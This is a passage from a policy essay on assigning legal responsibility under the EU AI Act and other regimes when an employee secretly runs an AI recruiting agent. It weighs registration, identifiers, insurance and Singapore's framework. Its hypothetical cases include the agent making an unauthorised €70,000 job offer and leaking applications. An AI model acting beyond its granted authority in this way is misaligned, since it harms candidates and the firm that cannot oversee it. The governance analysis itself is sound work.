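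They consider a new legal category for "base agents", general-purpose agents that many companies build into their own products. One example is an agent that evaluates people and could serve employers, universities and hospitals. The supplier of a base agent would have duties similar to those of a company that makes a general-purpose model, such as assessing and reducing serious risks.

There are good arguments for placing the duties on someone other than the deployer. Fixing a common fault once takes less work than leaving each customer to find it. The software around a model can add risks that the model's maker never assessed. An agent may also run on a model too small for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which under the Commission's guidelines generally cover those trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. But Hacker and Holweg argue that most of the risk comes from the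 underlying model, which the Act already covers, and that another layer of duties would burden the many small companies that build agents. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, though they expect the case for it to grow stronger as agents become more independent of any one model.

The proposed category of base-agent provider would probably not cover the recruiter's agent. Under the proposed rule, the provider would be whoever combines a general-purpose model with other software to make a base agent. OpenClaw comes without a model, so the recruiter does this herself, and it would be absurd to give her duties designed for a company with thousands of customers. The new category would be much more helpful to a firm that bought a finished product such as Microsoft's Scout.

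Most of Hacker and Holweg's other proposals still focus on the deployer. For high-risk uses, they propose rules on how often a deployer must review an autonomous agent's work, what the review must cover and how to document it. These rules would help in variant A, where the firm may not know how much checking is enough, but they wouldn't help a firm that doesn't know there is anything to review.

### Identifiers and registration

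*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, which could link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan proposes assigning identifiers to individual instances of a system, such as one chat session, and considers them most justified when a system makes payments or contacts real people, as an agent does when it sends a rejection email.

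*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the registration numbers of aircraft and businesses. The identifiers could help investigators after an incident, link an agent to the helpers it created, and let someone stop an agent that is causing harm without shutting down others. But attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether these schemes would work at scale.

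*Visibility into AI Agents* makes the deployer responsible for attaching the identifier, so in the recruiter's case the scheme relies on the party it is supposed to help find. The scheme becomes more useful if services refuse to deal with unlabelled agents. If the firm's email system admitted only registered programs, the recruiter would have to register her agent before it could use her mailbox, even if it ran on her own laptop. A determined user could still let the agent operate an ordinary browser under her own password.

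An identifier also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about identifiers that show only that an AI agent was involved. It proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person and to documents setting out the agent's authority. In variant C, the recruiter could enter her own name or the firm's, and the register would be wrong if she entered the firm's without permission.

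Hacker and Holweg suggest something similar for contracts, a "traffic light" that shows outsiders how much authority an agent has. It might show a candidate that the agent can arrange interviews but can't offer anyone a job. The person who received the unauthorised offer of €70,000 would then have known not to resign. But the party behind the agent chooses the colour, and in variant C that party is in practice the recruiter.

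### Laws for large developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced models, so the duties don't depend on who deployed a system. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in basing duties on what kind of company the developer is, because authorities don't have to classify each system by its intended use. There is also little doubt about who the developer is.

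Gardhouse and colleagues warn that laws aimed at large developers may miss capable agents from smaller organisations. The OpenClaw Foundation doesn't train models, so these laws don't cover it, however many people use its software. SB 53 is also mainly about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the harm done when a firm wrongly rejects an engineer is far below that threshold. Such laws are a sensible addition to rules for deployers but can't replace those rules.

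### Insurance

An insurer can influence people whom no authority inspects. It could charge the recruiter's firm less if the firm controls which programs can access the mailbox, much as insurers give discounts to customers who fit better locks. If the agent then leaked 300 applications, the insurer would pay without anyone first having to identify the deployer.

One proposal ties financial cover to the agent itself. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach would let people register agents at two levels. The basic level gives the agent a unique identifier. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if something goes wrong. A bond makes sense for an agent that trades with strangers, but it is less realistic for one that an employee sets up in five minutes and deletes a week later, because she would have to register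 it first.

Insuring the firm is more promising, since the policy could cover whatever employees do at work. But insurers set prices according to what customers tell them, and a firm can't disclose an agent it doesn't know about. An insurer that feared many hidden agents might exclude unapproved AI, which would remove the cover in variants C and D, where it matters most. Insurance also pays only when somebody has a valid claim, so an engineer whose rejection was mistaken but lawful would get nothing.

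### How Singapore divides responsibility

Singapore has tried to describe what each party should do without making any one of them responsible for everything. In January 2026, Minister Josephine Teo launched a guide at the World Economic Forum for organisations that want to use agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as one of the country's non-binding guidelines.

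The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), holds both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them accountable for what the agents do. Within an organisation, it suggests the following division:

- **Leaders** decide which uses to permit and what data agents may reach.
- **Product teams** build, test and monitor the agents.
- **Security teams** set basic protections and look for weaknesses.
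- **Users** attend training, follow the organisation's policies and report problems.

The organisation must in turn tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact if it malfunctions. IMDA gives the example of Workday, a software company whose own recruiting agent helps to screen candidates. Workday tells its staff in factsheets that the agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but can't make hiring decisions. The recruiter has no such factsheet for her agent, and her firm couldn't write one without knowing about the agent.

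This division is more realistic than a single list of deployer's duties because it gives employees responsibilities they can carry out. It works well in variant A, but much of it applies only after the organisation has given a "green light" to deployment, which never happens in variant C. The recruiter has not met her responsibility as a user to follow company policy, but the framework doesn't specify whether the firm is still accountable as the deployer.

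Some of the advice would help anyway. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person or department and recorded in a central system. It also recommends that users never be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A firm could apply that limit to its mailbox without knowing which agents exist, but the recruiter is already allowed to read every application, so her agent could read them too. To reduce the risk, the firm would have to give outside programs less access than it gives her.

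### A rule that work use is the employer's use

The alternatives above cover variant C only partly or not at all. A simpler reform would be to amend the AI Act so that an employer counts as the deployer of any AI system its employees use to do its work, whether or not it gave permission. Britain's Equality Act already makes employers liable in this way for discrimination by their employees, with a defence for employers that took reasonable steps to prevent it.

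The amendment would end the dispute over "authority" in variants A to D. A ban on agents would no longer move the deployer's duties to the recruiter, and a manager's silence wouldn't affect who the deployer is. The recruiter would still be the deployer if she used the agent for a private recruitment business, because that isn't the firm's work.

Without a defence, the rule would be harsh. A firm that had trained its staff, restricted the mailbox and searched for agents would be in breach as soon as one employee got round its controls. The law could therefore protect an employer from fines if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as:

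- controlling which outside programs can connect to sensitive accounts
- offering staff an approved tool for the same work
- having a named person decide on each rejection and record the reason
- checking for unapproved agents at regular intervals.

The employer should have to prove its precautions because it has the records, and the applicant doesn't.

The defence should protect the firm from fines but should not limit the applicants' rights. Once the firm finds the agent, it should have to stop the agent or supervise it properly, and tell the people the agent affected. Otherwise an applicant would have fewer rights against a careful firm than against a careless one. Duties that require knowledge of a particular system, such as assigning oversight, could begin when the firm discovers the agent or should have discovered it, so that firms would gain nothing by not looking.

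The most serious objection is that the rule would encourage employers to spy on their staff. The law could prevent this by counting only proportionate checks as reasonable and by stating that an employer doesn't need to monitor the content of employees' work or search their personal devices. In variant D, the firm would then have to control its mailbox but not the recruiter's laptop.

Small employers may also struggle to know which precautions are reasonable. A charity with four staff can't search its systems for agents as a bank does, though it can usually choose which programs connect to its email. Regulators could publish a short list of precautions for organisations of different sizes, as long as it didn't become a form that firms complete once and then ignore.

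Freelancers are harder to cover. If the rule applied only to employees, a firm could avoid it by paying a freelancer, like the recruiter in variant E, to do the same job. Extending it to every contractor would go too far, since a firm that hires a recruitment agency doesn't control the agency's software. The Commission takes a reasonable middle course at present, making the firm the deployer when a freelancer operates the system on its behalf and under its control. The firm could also require the freelancer by contract to disclose any agent that handles its applications.

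The European Commission could do part of this without new legislation. It is still preparing guidance on the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, and could state there that it treats employees' use of a system for work as the employer's use, even when the employer has forbidden it. The guidance wouldn't bind the courts. It also couldn't create a new defence, so employers would face the stricter half of the rule before the defence was available.
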